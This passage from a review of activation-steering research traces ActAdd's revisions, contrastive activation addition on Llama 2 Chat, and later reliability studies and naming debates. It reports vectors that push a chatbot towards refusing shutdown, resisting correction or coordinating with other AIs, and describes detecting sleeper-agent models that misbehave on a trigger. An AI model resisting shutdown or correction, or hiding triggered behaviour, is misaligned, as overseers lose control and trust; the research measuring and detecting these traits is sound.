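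| ICLR 2025 version | "sometimes preserving performance on off-target tasks" | "does not achieve SOTA" (state of the art) |

For this version, the group tested ActAdd and other methods on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, and doubled the number of toxicity prompts to 2,000. They added a "love" minus "hate" vector at layer 6 with a coefficient of 3. Toxicity fell by 20 per cent, a larger reduction than in October. The best of the other methods, Language Model Arithmetic with a classifier, lowered it by 29 per cent. Language Model Arithmetic combines the outputs of several models instead of changing the activations of one.

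| Method on RealToxicityPrompts | October toxicity | October disfluency | Later toxicity | Later disfluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.134 | 8.9 | 0.127 | 16.0 |
| ActAdd | 0.112 | 13.8 | 0.101 | 20.4 |
| PREADD | 0.122 | 56.6 | 0.099 | 16.7 |
| FUDGE | 0.128 | 22.1 | 0.103 | 16.2 |
| Language Model Arithmetic with classifier | not tested | not tested | 0.090 | 16.1 |

(The October figures are for OPT, except that FUDGE used a version of GPT-2.)

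The authors explain that ActAdd at first seemed to be state of the art, but that stronger methods had since appeared and ActAdd did not do well across datasets. They do not mention the change in the results for PREADD, which had been in the October comparison. In October, PREADD was more toxic than ActAdd and about six times as disfluent as the unsteered model. In the later test, it reduced toxicity about as well as ActAdd and was hardly less fluent than the unsteered model. The most likely reason is that the borrowed October figures were based on a different measure of disfluency, although the change of model may also have mattered. ActAdd had lost the advantage in fluency that the authors had relied on when they dismissed stronger rivals.

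The new dataset came from /pol/, a politics board notorious for abuse. On this dataset, ActAdd lowered toxicity by 6 per cent, less than any of the five other methods, the best of which lowered it by 37 per cent. ActAdd also raised disfluency from 19.3 to 48.0, while none of the others went above 22.8. The factual test on ConceptNet could not have detected this loss of fluency.

ActAdd did better on film reviews. It turned 39.5 per cent of positive reviews negative and 34.9 per cent of negative reviews positive, while an unsteered model did so about a fifth of the time. Language Model Arithmetic did better than ActAdd in both directions, PREADD did better in one, and FUDGE did worse in both. But ActAdd's text was again the least fluent. The group had also changed the classifier that judges sentiment, which is a reason not to compare these percentages with October's. Unsteered Llama 3 had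 turned 41.7 per cent of negative reviews positive in October, but the figure was 20 per cent in the new setup.

A plain prompt scored only 26.5 and 24.6 per cent, so ActAdd beat prompting in this test, though its output was somewhat less fluent. Wu and colleagues found the opposite on Gemma-2, where prompting ranked first. Both results can be right, because a prompt's success depends on its wording and on how well the model follows instructions. Wu and colleagues also tested how well methods detect a concept in a model's activations, and the difference between two averages was among the best. So a difference of activations can contain good information about a concept without being the best way to make a model express it.

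The ICLR version also concedes that finetuning is better understood and more flexible than ActAdd, and that prompting is more flexible and "even cheaper". It expresses doubt that activation engineering could teach a model a new skill. But the earlier claim still appears on the MATS website, which displays the October abstract by Turner, Thiergart and colleagues.

### The referees

Leech links to the paper's ICLR submission on OpenReview and lists the work as a preprint, but his page gives no scores, referee reports or decision. Any connection between the referees' criticisms and the changes to the paper is therefore a guess based on the texts.

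The new title was on arXiv before the ICLR referees reported, so they did not suggest it. The authors also thank an anonymous referee from ICML, another machine-learning conference, for "extremely thoughtful comments", which implies that the paper had been under review there too. They don't say what the comments were, so it is unclear whether that referee had anything to do with the renaming. They had also asked people in their own circle to read a draft, including Kwa, who had objected strongly to "value editing".

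The ICLR version runs the competing methods under common conditions, adds a second dataset and drops the claim to the state of the art. A sceptical referee would request such changes, but the weaknesses they address were obvious in the October text, so the authors may have made the changes unprompted.

There is still no direct test of ActAdd against task vectors, even though the group measured toxicity, the task suggested in the thread, in detail. The group left finetuning out of the October comparison because it wanted to consider only lighter methods, and the later comparison included neither finetuning nor task vectors. Limiting the paper this way was reasonable, but it left the critics' best question unanswered. Referees were more favorable to contrastive activation addition, for which Rimsky and colleagues received an Outstanding Paper Award at ACL in August 2024.

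### Forward passes, values and goals

The group also rewrote the maze work as a paper and put it on arXiv in October 2023, with a note that it was under review at ICLR 2024. The note shows only that the group had submitted it. In March, Turner had described goals as something one could modify algebraically. The paper's abstract still discusses the network's goals, but it describes the intervention literally, as "combining forward passes".

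The ActAdd paper dropped the name "algebraic value editing" but kept the word "algebraic" in one heading, "Algebraic combination of forward passes", where it describes only the arithmetic. The authors were surprised that forward passes on separate prompts could be combined in a model that had not been trained to allow it. They took this as evidence that the model represents features as directions in its activations, so that the direction from hate to love, for example, is roughly the same in many texts.

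"Value" still appears in another heading, "Value alignment of LLMs". Value alignment commonly means getting AI systems to act on human values, so the word here refers to what the authors hope the technique will be useful for rather than what it edits. Under this heading, they imagine that later methods might have something like a "Be helpful" vector. This is very close to the niceness vector of the algebraic value-editing conjecture, though they no longer present it as a named conjecture.

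The language of goals lasted well into 2024. Turner and colleagues speculated that activation engineering changes which goals are active in a model, and suggested that ordinary prompts work by activating some goals in preference to others. In their conclusion they stated without hedging that activation engineering "allows us to compose and reweight model goals at inference time". They had measured a tendency to write about weddings, but nothing that was clearly a goal. The ICLR version on Leech's website omits these sentences and uses "goal" only for the researchers' own aim of having the model continue a film review with the opposite sentiment.

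## Contrastive activation addition

A second project tested traits that matter more to alignment researchers than the topic or tone of a text. In December 2023, Rimsky and colleagues released a paper on steering Llama 2 Chat, a family of open chatbots from Meta, towards or away from behaviours such as flattering the user, refusing requests and accepting correction. Turner was the first author of the ActAdd paper and is the last of the six authors here. (The first author, Nina Rimsky, now publishes as Nina Panickssery.)

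The main change was to average over hundreds of contrast pairs, which the GPT-2-XL post had listed as something the group had not tried. Besides the Outstanding Paper Award, Rimsky and colleagues received an ACL award for work on ethics, bias and fairness.

### From answer letters to a vector

Contrastive activation addition (CAA) starts with multiple-choice questions that have two options, one showing the behaviour and one showing its opposite. One question about corrigibility, the willingness to let people correct or change a system, asks the model to consent to using more slang. In option A the model consents, and in option B it does not. Each question and its two options, followed by "(A)", form one text of a contrast pair, and the same question and options followed by "(B)" form the other. The program runs the model on both texts and records the residual stream at the answer letter.

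The two texts differ only in the letter, so neither needs padding. Their activations at the letter differ because of the letter itself and any information the layers have carried over from the option it stands for. In early layers, the activations separate only into an A group and a B group. About a third of the way through the model, they also begin to separate by behaviour. For refusal, this happens abruptly between layers 9 and 10 of the smaller model.

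A single letter can stand for a behaviour because the model usually then justifies whatever answer it has just given. For example, when the text already contained the sycophantic answer to a question from a Sikh user, Llama 2 went on to agree with the user completely.

If *D* is the set of questions and *a*(*p*, *c*) is the stream at the chosen layer when question *p* ends in letter *c*, the steering vector is

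*v* = (1/|*D*|) · Σ [*a*(*p*, *c*₊) − *a*(*p*, *c*₋)],

where *c*₊ is the letter of the option that shows the behaviour and *c*₋ is the other letter. While the model writes its reply, the program adds a multiple of *v* at every position after the user's prompt. Rimsky and colleagues also rescaled the vectors for different behaviours to a common length, so that a coefficient of 1 means a push of the same size for each.

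To see what averaging does, suppose the first of three activations rises with sycophancy, while the other two respond to incidental differences in wording.

| Pair | Sycophantic answer | Honest answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (6, 5, 2) | (2, 2, 3) | (4, 3, −1) |
| 2 | (7, 1, 0) | (2, 2, 2) | (5, −1, −2) |
| 3 | (4, 0, 4) | (1, 2, 1) | (3, −2, 3) |
| Average | | | (4, 0, 0) |

A vector from pair 1 alone would point about 38 degrees away from the sycophancy direction, but the average points straight along it. The example's numbers were chosen so that the differences unrelated to sycophancy cancel exactly. In a real model, unrelated differences that vary randomly from pair to pair shrink roughly with the square root of the number of pairs, so averaging 100 pairs would reduce them to about a tenth. Averaging does not shrink an unrelated difference that all the pairs share. If the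 sycophantic answer were always A, the vector would partly represent the letter A, so the sycophantic answer has to be A in some pairs and B in others.

### How it differs from ActAdd

| | ActAdd | CAA |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | One pair of short prompts | 290 to 1,000 pairs per behaviour |
| Reads activations at | Every position of the pair | The answer letter |
| Adds the vector at | The first few positions of the user's prompt | Every position after the user's prompt |
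| Models | GPT-2-XL, then OPT and LLaMA-3 | Llama 2 Chat with 7 and 13 billion weights |
| Evaluation | Perplexity, word counts, toxicity, sentiment | 50 unseen questions per behaviour; GPT-4's ratings of free text |

Rimsky and colleagues describe ActAdd as adding its vector at the first token position, and *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) also mentions only one position. That description fits a pair of single words, but the vector from the longer wedding pair changed activations at about six positions.

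ActAdd alters activations at the start of the prompt and relies on later layers to carry the change forward, whereas CAA directly alters the activations from which the model predicts each new token. In the Alignment Forum post *Steering Llama-2 with contrastive activation additions*, Panickssery, Schulz and colleagues (2024) described adding the same vector throughout the reply as changing one bias. They claimed that adding a sycophancy vector beat finetuning and few-shot prompting (putting worked examples in the prompt) at increasing or reducing sycophancy.

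The choice of model also matters. GPT-2-XL is a base model, trained only to continue text, so steering may just have made it imitate a different writer. Llama 2 Chat was trained further on human feedback to answer as one fairly consistent assistant, so that explanation is less plausible for changes in its answers, though still possible.

### Seven behaviours

For five of the seven behaviours, Rimsky and colleagues used questions that Anthropic had published for testing language models. For the other two, hallucination and refusal, they generated questions with GPT-4. They tried every layer and found the largest effects around layer 13 in the smaller model and layer 14 or 15 in the larger one.

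The table gives results for the smaller model at layer 13, with coefficients of −1, 0 and +1. The multiple-choice figures are the average probability of the answer that shows the behaviour. The free-text figures are GPT-4's ratings out of 10.

| Behaviour | Choice, −1 | Choice, 0 | Choice, +1 | Text, −1 | Text, 0 | Text, +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.94 |
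| Corrigibility | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.91 | 2.30 | 2.82 | 4.70 |
| Hallucination | 0.39 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 2.60 | 3.28 | 3.84 |
| Myopic reward (preferring less now to more later) | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.20 | 1.65 | 4.38 |
| "Survival instinct" | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.62 | 4.28 | 4.75 | 5.66 |
| Sycophancy | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 1.26 |
| Refusal | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 4.60 | 4.62 | 4.62 |

A high score for "survival instinct" means the opposite of what the name suggests. Adding the vector made the model invite people to unplug it, and subtracting the vector made it withhold consent.

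The paper's claim that CAA consistently steers all seven behaviours is slightly too strong. Adding the sycophancy vector lowered the multiple-choice score from 0.69 to 0.62, and from 0.63 to 0.60 in the larger model. Yet the same vector doubled the sycophancy rating in free text, from a very low base. The refusal vector greatly changed the model's multiple-choice answers but barely changed its free text. Multiple-choice results are therefore a poor guide to what the model will write. The researchers kept the coefficients small because larger ones made the text worse.

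The researchers also chose the best layer using the same 50 questions on which they report the effect, which tends to flatter a method.

These behaviours are much closer than weddings to the "alignment-relevant" properties in the algebraic value-editing conjecture, and averaging over many prompts resembles the conjecture's method for making a niceness vector. But the tests only measure what a chatbot says about hypothetical situations, such as whether it would agree to a change in its programming, without requiring it to accept one. The scores therefore don't show whether the vector changed anything deep enough to support the conjecture.

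Vectors computed in the base version of Llama 2 also worked in the chat version, especially between layers 10 and 15. Training on human feedback apparently left these directions mostly unchanged.

### Prompts, finetuning and general knowledge

The researchers compared CAA with system prompts, which are standing instructions placed before the conversation, on the larger model. Each prompt was a single sentence asking for a behaviour or its opposite. When the aim was to increase a behaviour, the vector alone beat the prompt alone for four of the seven behaviours, and using both beat the prompt alone for all except sycophancy and refusal.

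Some of the prompts were weak baselines. When prompted to hallucinate a lot, the model scored 0.52 on hallucination, slightly below the 0.54 it scored with no prompt. With the vector, it scored 0.78. Rimsky and colleagues conceded that better prompts might do better, but argued that CAA was more reliable because it doesn't require searching for a prompt. CAA still requires collecting several hundred contrast pairs and searching for a layer and a coefficient.

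The group also finetuned the smaller model on the same questions. In free text, finetuning alone increased five of the seven behaviours more than the vector alone did. Adding the vector to a finetuned model pushed three behaviours further in both directions, but it lowered refusal in the model finetuned to refuse, from 5.34 to 4.42. The vector took under five minutes on one GPU, while finetuning took ten minutes on two.

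Sycophancy was the main case in which the vector outperformed finetuning. In free text, the model finetuned to be sycophantic scored 0.00, and the vector scored 1.26. The finetuned model had chosen the sycophantic answer to only 44 per cent of the unseen multiple-choice questions, so it had not learned the behaviour even in that format. Rimsky and colleagues nevertheless attributed the result to finetuning's failure to generalise from multiple-choice questions to free text, though they acknowledge that they did not optimise the finetuning.

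To check whether steering did damage, they tested the larger model on 570 questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, with each question reduced to two options. The model gave the correct answer an average probability of 0.63 without steering and between 0.57 and 0.65 with it, which they considered no significant effect. But random guessing would score 0.50, so the worst case, subtracting the hallucination vector, removed nearly half of the model's margin over guessing.

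### Answers that move the wrong way

All these scores are averages over many questions. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, looked at how the vector affected individual ones. They built CAA vectors for 40 datasets, mostly about a model's opinions and character, in Llama 2 7B Chat and in Qwen 1.5 14B Chat, from the Chinese company Alibaba. For each question they computed

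*m* = logit(*c*₊) − logit(*c*₋),

where a logit is the raw score a model gives a token before it turns scores into probabilities. They measured *m* at seven coefficients from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line. Its slope, which they call steerability, is positive when the vector works as intended.

In every dataset, the slope varied widely between questions and was negative for some. In several datasets, the vector had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half of the questions. An average can hide this, because if a vector raises *m* by 3 on half of the questions and lowers it by 1 on the rest, the average still rises by 1. Corrigibility was among the more dependable behaviours. The myopic reward questions split into two clusters that responded differently.

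Part of the variation came from the answer letters. Tan and colleagues had randomised which letter stood for the behaviour, so the vector should not have favoured either. Even so, the corrigibility vector worked better when the corrigible answer was B, and the vector for a dataset on self-awareness worked better when the target answer was A. This bias affects how far the answer moves, whatever the starting point, so it differs from an ordinary preference for one letter. In many datasets, most of the variation had no known cause.

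They also tested each vector on prompts with added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Vectors that worked well on the original prompts usually worked on the changed ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen. The vectors carried over less well when the new instructions changed the model's behaviour more, although this relationship was weak. This matters because people mostly want to steer a model towards things it does not already do.

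Tan and colleagues added the vector only at the last token, while Rimsky and colleagues added it throughout the reply. Tan's group tested only one-letter replies, for which the two methods should be nearly equivalent. They did not test free text, where the sycophancy vector had done better.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that CAA is more reliable when the differences from separate pairs point in similar directions and the positive and negative activations are clearly separated. As in the invented example above, if the differences point in different directions, their average may be a direction that few of them share.

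Hao, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering*, found diminishing returns from adding examples beyond about 80. The square-root rule predicts something similar, since averaging 80 pairs already reduces random noise to about a ninth of its size in a single pair. They also found that these methods are reliable only in settings like the one the examples came from, and that hostile inputs can reverse the intended effect.

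### A fixed setting and fresh tests

The most thorough recent test is *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026), a preprint that covers the same seven behaviours in four models with 7 or 8 billion weights. Raj chose a layer using one set of questions, chose a coefficient that kept losses on three general benchmarks within a limit, then fixed both before testing on new questions. This avoids choosing the layer on the test questions.

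The probability of the intended answer rose by an average of 0.125 on the questions used for selection and 0.124 on the new ones. For Llama 2 7B Chat, Raj's procedure selected layers 11 to 13, close to the layer that Rimsky and colleagues had used, so their reuse of test questions probably did little harm. Raj's result is also compatible with Tan's, because it concerns averages, which can be stable even when many individual answers move the wrong way.

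Raj also checked whether adding any vector of the same size would have worked. Random vectors produced almost no gain, and neither did vectors computed from the same pairs after randomly swapping which answer counted as positive. For a third check, Raj followed *SteerCheck* (2026), a study of how to tell whether a vector's effect comes from its direction, and used random vectors that disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated prompts as much as the real vector did. These had almost no effect on the target behaviour. These checks provide much better evidence than the single random vector the group had tried on GPT-2-XL.

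Keeping the model's other abilities intact was harder. There were 56 combinations of model, behaviour and direction. In the table, a setting passes if its effect and the model's benchmark accuracy both held up on new questions.

| Permitted loss of accuracy | Combinations with a usable coefficient | Passed on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 24 | 9 |
| 3 percentage points | 55 | 40 |
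| 5 percentage points | 56 | 43 |

The poor result at 1 point may be partly statistical. Raj required the lower end of a confidence interval to stay within the limit, and with about 1,500 questions per benchmark, chance alone can push that lower end outside the limit.

Steering also harmed abilities outside the three benchmarks. At the 3-point setting, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 6.6 per cent on average, and accuracy on school mathematics problems fell by about 10 points. The mathematics figure is based on only 64 questions, and the fall was statistically clear in just 14 of the 56 cases. Hao and colleagues had also found that steering raises perplexity, but that larger models were less affected, so Raj's results may overstate the damage for large models.

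Raj then had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rate free-text replies from 0 to 4, without telling it which replies the vector had affected. Sycophancy changed as intended, with average ratings of 1.35 after subtraction, 2.29 without steering and 2.77 after addition. Subtraction lowered refusal from 2.62 to 2.25, but addition also lowered it, to 2.51. Hallucination rose from 1.86 to about 2.08 with both addition and subtraction. In Llama 3.1, some steered replies never ended.

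No human raters checked these scores. But the pattern for sycophancy and refusal resembles what Rimsky and colleagues found three years earlier, using a different judge and mostly different models. Their hallucination results looked better than Raj's.

### Stronger prompts

Rimsky and colleagues compared CAA with one-sentence prompts. Wu and colleagues, whose benchmark ranked prompting first, had a language model write a prompt for each of 500 concepts. They also tested a method similar to CAA, which subtracts the average activations over 72 texts without a concept from the average over 72 texts with it. For each concept, they tried 14 steering strengths and used the one that worked best on other instructions.

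Another language model gave every reply 0, 1 or 2 points for expressing the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is zero if any of them is zero. These are averages over two layers in each size of Gemma-2:

| Method | 2 billion weights | 9 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT, the best finetuning method | 0.71 | 0.77 |
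| LoRA, a common light form of finetuning | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Difference of averages | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.16 | 0.17 |

Prompting improved a great deal with the size of the model, while the difference of averages did not improve at all.

This is an imperfect test of CAA because GPT-4o-mini wrote the texts with the concept, while Gemma wrote the texts without it, in answer to other instructions. The vector therefore probably contains some of the difference between the two models' writing, which averaging cannot remove because all the examples share it. CAA avoids this by using pairs that differ by one letter. Many of the concepts were also closer to particular words or subjects than to behaviours like sycophancy. Still, the gap between 0.24 and 1.07 is too large to attribute to flawed examples without further evidence.

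Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) reply in *Steering LLMs?* by defending a different method, sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They found that these features steer almost as well as LoRA if one uses labelled examples to choose and name them. This finding leaves the low score for averaged vectors unchallenged.

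Siddique, Khalid and colleagues had more success in *Shifting Perspectives*, where they made eight vectors to reduce social biases, such as those about age, gender and race. The vectors did better than prompting in every comparison. The average improvement was 12.8 per cent on the benchmark used for tuning, but 8.3 and 1 per cent on two others. The smaller gains are consistent with Hao and colleagues' finding that steering works best on inputs similar to the examples used to make the vector, though the benchmarks also differ in other ways.

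Turner later tried steering vectors on Google's Gemini models. In a 2025 report, he and Mark Kurzeja say that CAA had done well on Gemini 1.0, but that early evidence suggested it did not carry over to Gemini 1.5. They switched to BiDPO, which optimises a vector so that adding it makes correct answers more likely and subtracting it makes them less likely. The group's earlier method had not needed optimisation, which had distinguished it from that of Subramani and colleagues.

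On the first version of Gemini 1.5, BiDPO raised scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, by more than 10 per cent and mostly preserved other abilities. After Google updated the model, the BiDPO vector still raised the score of the smaller Gemini 1.5 model from 75 to 92.6 per cent, but putting the 256 training examples in the prompt raised it to 95. An internal client who had strongly preferred the steered model to one with a system prompt now strongly preferred the prompted one.

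The team ended the project, and the report calls the result "largely negative". Turner and Kurzeja also came to doubt whether TruthfulQA measures truthfulness. Looking back, they noted that the first version of Gemini 1.5 had been unusually poor at learning from examples in its prompt. The same 256 examples had raised that version's TruthfulQA score by only about 4 points.

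## Which names researchers use now

CAA became the standard example of a steering method despite the disappointing results on Gemini. In *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*, Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 130 papers and picked eight typical methods to describe. They listed CAA first and left out ActAdd, which they described elsewhere as early work that subtracted a single pair of inputs. This may be partly because they preferred highly cited papers from top conferences, and ActAdd was still a preprint.

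CAA standardised little of the field's vocabulary besides its own name. Subramani and colleagues had already introduced "steering vector", and researchers still disagree about what to call the family of methods.

### One calculation, many names

Researchers use "CAA" quite consistently. *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026) defines it as a method that "averages the activation differences between completions that do and do not show a behavior", and credits it to Rimsky and colleagues. Joschka Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, uses CAA as its example of a steering-vector method. Raj used the full name in a title nearly three years after the original paper.

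The calculation inside CAA has several other names. Wehner and colleagues call it "Difference-in-Means", and *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) shortens that to "Diff-Mean". *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) describes a "contrastive activation methodology" and credits it to Chen and colleagues, who introduced persona vectors at Anthropic in 2025. But the paper computes the average difference between positive and negative activations, as CAA does, and adds it at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B.

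The same subtraction can produce either a steering vector or a detector, depending on how the experimenter uses the result. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes how MacDiarmid and colleagues detected "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a trigger appears in the input. They averaged a model's activations over prompts in which an assistant admits to doing something dangerous, and subtracted the average for prompts in which it denies this. They then measured how far new activations pointed along the resulting "detector direction", without adding it to anything. This separated triggered from ordinary inputs almost perfectly. MacDiarmid had worked on both the maze paper and ActAdd, so he knew he could also add such a vector to activations.

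Two papers can both report a "steering direction from contrast pairs" but calculate it differently and get nearly unrelated vectors. CAA averages the differences between positive and negative activations. A popular alternative is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most. *Where Steering Signals Come From* applies PCA to the differences after centring them, which means subtracting their average from each, and so removes the vector that CAA uses. For the three invented sycophancy pairs used earlier to illustrate CAA, PCA gives a direction about 78 degrees away from the average with centring and about 9 degrees away without it. Averaging seems to be the safer choice, since Wehner and colleagues report that it performed best in six of the seven papers that had compared such calculations.

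### Steering vectors, steering, addition and engineering

"Steering vector" is the most widely shared of these terms. *Steer2Edit* (2026) uses it for a vector in a model's hidden representations that "correlates with a target attribute" and is added to the activations as the model runs. Subramani and colleagues also added their vectors to the activations, but each vector stood for a sentence rather than an attribute.

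Beyond that core usage, the terms vary. Braun calls steering vectors "a family of methods". *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) uses "steering vector" for the whole intervention, "steering direction" for the vector itself and "steering factor" for the coefficient. An appendix to *Steer2Adapt* (2026) uses "control vector", "steering direction" and "steering vector" almost interchangeably. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) refers to steering vectors "obtained in weight space", so the old confusion with task vectors persists.

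"Activation steering" means using such a vector, and researchers mainly disagree about whether it has to involve addition. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) defines it as "adding directions to intermediate activations", citing work by Turner, Rimsky, Zou, Li and their colleagues. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) describes it only as "modifying intermediate activations at inference time", which would also cover rotating them or switching some off. "Steering" alone is used even more loosely. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) notes that some researchers use the word for prompting, but restricts it to "inference-time activation engineering".

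Even that restriction leaves out some recent work. *VSPO* (2026) adds vectors during training to give the model a wider range of behaviour to learn from. The resulting change is meant to persist after the additions stop, whereas the 2023 method was attractive partly because its effects did not persist.

"Activation addition" still has both of the meanings it had in 2023, but the full name and the abbreviation are coming to mean different things. The full name often means the general operation *h* + *c* · *v*, whatever the source of *v*. *Steering at the Source* (2026) applies persona vectors "via *Activation Addition*", which it says "amplifies or suppresses a specific feature". It credits the operation to a 2024 source, apparently Arditi and colleagues' paper on how models refuse requests. The abbreviation "ActAdd" still refers to the method from Turner's group, as in *A Geometric Account*,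 which lists ActAdd and CAA as separate methods.

Turner's group coined the name "activation engineering" for this family of methods. Braun credits them with the term and treats "representation engineering", from Andy Zou and colleagues, as another name for the same thing. Wehner and colleagues also report that people use the terms interchangeably, but they chose "representation engineering" because one can control a model's representations by changing its weights as well as its activations. They use it for any technique that manipulates "representations of a model in order to control its behavior". That makes it broader than activation engineering, although they exclude methods that work only on the prompt or on the choice of output words. Hao and colleagues use a narrower name, "contrastive activation engineering", for methods that use contrasting examples.

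### What the rival names commit a user to

Kenneth Li and colleagues' term "inference-time intervention" means only acting on a model while it runs. Their own method was much more specific, using probes to choose where to add vectors. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* uses the phrase in a heading that covers the whole area. Taken literally, the phrase could also cover changes to how a program picks words from a model's predictions.

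"Representation engineering" commits its user to more. In Zou's vocabulary, a researcher first reads a representation and then controls it. Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, explain the reading step, which Zou's group called Linear Artificial Tomography. The researcher shows the model a text, asks it to consider the amount of some concept in it, such as honesty, and records the activations at the last token. Doing the same with a contrasting text and applying PCA to the differences gives a "reading vector" *v*. To control the model, one can then remove that direction from its activations *R*:

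*R*′ = *R* − (*R* · *v* / |*v*|²) *v*.

If *R* is (3, 4) and *v* is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). This removes however much of the direction is present in the input, whereas activation addition shifts every input by the same amount.

This vocabulary implies that the model has a representation of honesty and that the procedure has found it. Activation addition requires neither assumption, because a vector can change a model's output for reasons nobody understands. The assumptions may also hold only in part, since a good reading vector may be a poor control vector. According to *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions*, Frising and Balcells found directions for the Big Five personality traits that worked well as probes but less well for steering.

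The name "persona vector" implies that the vector represents part of a model's personality. Chen and colleagues compute one by giving a model system prompts that encourage or suppress a trait, such as sycophancy, and comparing its activations. The arithmetic is close to CAA's. They use the vectors to monitor shifts in a model's character as well as to change it. Because the name describes what the vector represents, it is closer to "value editing" than "steering vector" is, but it implies a more modest claim, since sycophancy can be observed in a model's replies.

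A steering vector's name, such as "utilitarian", may describe the examples researchers used to build it better than it describes what the vector does. *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* reports that, across eleven models and six moral systems, vectors built to favour one system over another could be used in place of each other.

### Steering without simple addition

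Two replacements for addition have kept the word "steering". Postmus and Abreu (2024), in *Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors*, multiply the activations by a "steering matrix" instead of adding a vector:

*h*′ = *β* · *C* · *h*.

The matrix *C* is a conceptor, which summarises the directions in which a set of example activations is large or small. It shrinks new activations along directions the examples rarely use and mostly preserves them along the others. If *λ* measures how strongly the examples use a direction, the conceptor multiplies that direction by

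*λ* / (*λ* + *α*⁻²),

where the researcher chooses *α*. They found that 0.1 worked best, which makes *α*⁻² equal to 100. A direction with *λ* = 900 keeps 90 per cent of its size, one with *λ* = 100 keeps half, and one with *λ* = 1 almost disappears. The number *β* then rescales the result.

They tested this on GPT-J with simple tasks such as giving the opposite of a word.

| Method | Opposites | Capitals of countries | English to French |
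|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 20.5% | 32.0% | 18.9% |
| Addition, centred | 31.2% | 63.9% | 34.3% |
| Conceptor | 52.1% | 81.6% | 59.0% |
| Conceptor, centred | 52.8% | 85.3% | 61.3% |

These gains are large, but the vectors in the plain "addition" row were averages of positive examples, with nothing subtracted. CAA and ActAdd both subtract, and the improvement from centring suggests that subtraction matters a lot. So the comparison doesn't show that conceptors would beat CAA, and results on one-word tasks are weak evidence about behaviours like sycophancy.

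In 2026, the interpretability company Goodfire published *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*. The paper objects to the usual approach of moving activations in a straight line, which it calls "linear steering", and proposes following the curved surfaces, or manifolds, on which a model arranges related concepts. Its main example is the days of the week. When Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as which day comes five days after Sunday, its activations for the seven days form a rough circle.

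If the days of the week lie on a perfect circle, the straight line from Monday to Friday passes close to the centre, where there is no day. At its midpoint, the activations are only 22 per cent as far from the centre as any day is. No single vector can move every day to the next, because the vector that turns Monday into Tuesday points 154 degrees away from the one that turns Thursday into Friday. Goodfire found that linear steering in Llama sometimes produced words that were not days, while moving around the circle shifted the prediction smoothly from one day to the next.

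Goodfire reports similar results for months, letters and ages, and for a model that predicts the position of a car on a hill. These concepts have an obvious order, and some have an obvious cycle. It is less clear what curve would run from dishonesty to honesty, so the examples do not show that linear steering is wrong for the behaviours CAA targets. Goodfire also uses "activation steering" for both linear and curved steering, and keeps "steering vector" for the linear kind. If that usage spreads, "steering vector" will refer to only one kind of activation steering.

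### What remains of "algebraic value editing"

The name "algebraic value editing" was still in use at least a month after it was officially replaced. In October 2023, Eddie Wei presented *The Algebraic Value-Editing Conjecture in Deep Reinforcement Learning* at MIT PRIMES, a research programme for school students. His slides repeat the conjecture's original wording, including the niceness vector, and cite the maze post. He replaces the cheese with a key, and subtracting the resulting "key vector" should make the agent ignore the key.

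Wei trained agents in two small grid worlds, with a more limited view than the mouse had, but he listed replicating the maze results there as future work, so the slides add no evidence for the conjecture. They do show how the name could mislead, because even a key vector that worked perfectly would still fall far short of making deep changes to "alignment-relevant" properties.

Turner used the name AVEC again in his comment after "Golden Gate Claude", treating it as an earlier name for activation engineering. He recalled giving a 60 per cent chance to the technique being "a big deal for LLMs", but the forecast he quoted underneath was only about quickly changing a language model's values. In the same passage, he described himself as "ambivalent" about strong versions of the conjecture.

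Researchers still use the separate words, but the choice between them matters less. Wehner and colleagues sorted the papers they reviewed by what researchers had tried to steer. They counted 56 successes and 8 failures for broad behaviours such as honesty, but only 7 successes and 1 failure for "values, goals, and ethical principles". A reported success in the second group may mean only that the model wrote different things about ethics.

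"Algebra" now usually refers to combining vectors. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* mentions an "orthogonalized vector algebra" for personality, in which researchers adjust the vectors to be at right angles to one another. Postmus and Abreu use a more literal algebra, which applies AND, OR and NOT to conceptors. Combining two conceptors with AND worked better than averaging two steering vectors on all three combined tasks they tried.

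These efforts respond to a problem with the original hope of mixing many vectors freely. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) tested 36 vectors, using up to four at once. The more vectors the researchers added, the less clearly the model showed each trait and the less coherent its text became. No method they tried for combining the vectors avoided this.

### Who gets the credit

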